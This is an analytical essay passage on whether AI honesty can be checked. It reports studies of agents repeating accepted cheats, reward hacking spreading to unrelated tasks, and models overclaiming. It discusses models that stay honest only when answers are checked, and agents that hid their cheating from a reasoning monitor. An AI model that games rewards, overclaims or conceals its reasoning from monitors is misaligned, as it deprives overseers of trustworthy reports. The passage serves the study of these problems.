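Cheating sometimes carries over from one problem to the next. In Vaid's experiments, among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem came with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Training may have a more lasting effect. Vaid cites several studies in which reward hacking learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement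 Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes a paper reporting that one line added to the training prompt, telling the model that such hacking was acceptable, could prevent the wider misbehaviour. The blogger objects that a fix that depends on the wording of a prompt does not solve the problem.

Greater ability does not seem to make models more honest. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, found overclaiming in 6.4 to 68.2 percent of assessments, depending on the model. Two models with almost the same overall score had rates of 9.7 and 32.6 percent. This suggests developers can train for honesty separately from ability, though the study cannot show which training choices made the difference.

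### Correct answers and hidden motives

Morris's model of human advisers suggests a further limit. In it, an adviser suspected of bias gains little from being right, because a biased adviser with the same evidence would have said the same thing. Developers face a similar problem when they suspect that an AI model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something they did not intend. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that a model is honest only when someone can check its answer. Such a model and an honest one would do equally well on checked questions, so a thousand correct answers would leave the chance at 10 percent.

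The analogy is loose because Morris's official knows which way a biased adviser leans, whereas a model may have no aims of its own, or aims that nobody has guessed. Developers, unlike the official, can also run the same model thousands of times and conceal which answers they will check, so that the model can't be honest only on those. Concealment works less well for moral questions, because a model could recognise that nobody will ever check its answers to them.

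Morris's official could trust an adviser who proved what her evidence had been. A model's written reasoning looks like a similar proof, and in formal mathematics a program can verify every step. In other fields, a right answer may rest on a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical physics, found that giving models computing tools greatly reduced their calculation errors but left conceptual errors at about the same level. Written reasoning can also omit what actually caused an answer. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read agents' reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

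Sources are easier to verify. *K-Bench* shows that a program can record whether a model checked its sources, and developers could reward that directly. But a genuine source proves only that some evidence exists. A model could still leave out opposing evidence, as a researcher can when choosing which findings to disclose.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might eventually reveal more. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe, a simple statistical test applied to a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones in a logic task. After further training taught the model to bluff, the researchers could still use the probe to identify the right answer, which is good evidence that the model had not simply lost the ability to tell true from false. But the model was small, and the researchers knew the right answers when they built the probe. The probe also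 doesn't show why a model that represents the truth says something else.

### What to check and what to judge

Chandra and colleagues describe a division of labour that already works in theoretical physics, in which an agent can do a well-defined calculation for less than $3 on average and people decide which calculations are worth doing. In the researchers' experience, current agents choose problems poorly and rarely switch to a simpler question when one proves too hard, though the researchers did not measure this. People also had to correct the answer key, with help from a model that had got the answers right.

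The same arrangement could extend to much practical advice. Optimists are right that developers could check more of it than they do today, because a plan contains forecasts, calculations and citations that can each be marked separately. People would still need to audit the answer keys, keep some tests hidden and write criteria that penalise errors as well as omissions. Sceptics have a stronger case about the parts that can't be checked, since good marks on the checkable parts are weak evidence about the rest. A model can tell the carer how much pension she would lose and cite the rule, and a program can check both. But she has to decide for herself whether her parent's last years are worth that loss, and she has reason to be wary if the model seems quick to agree with her.
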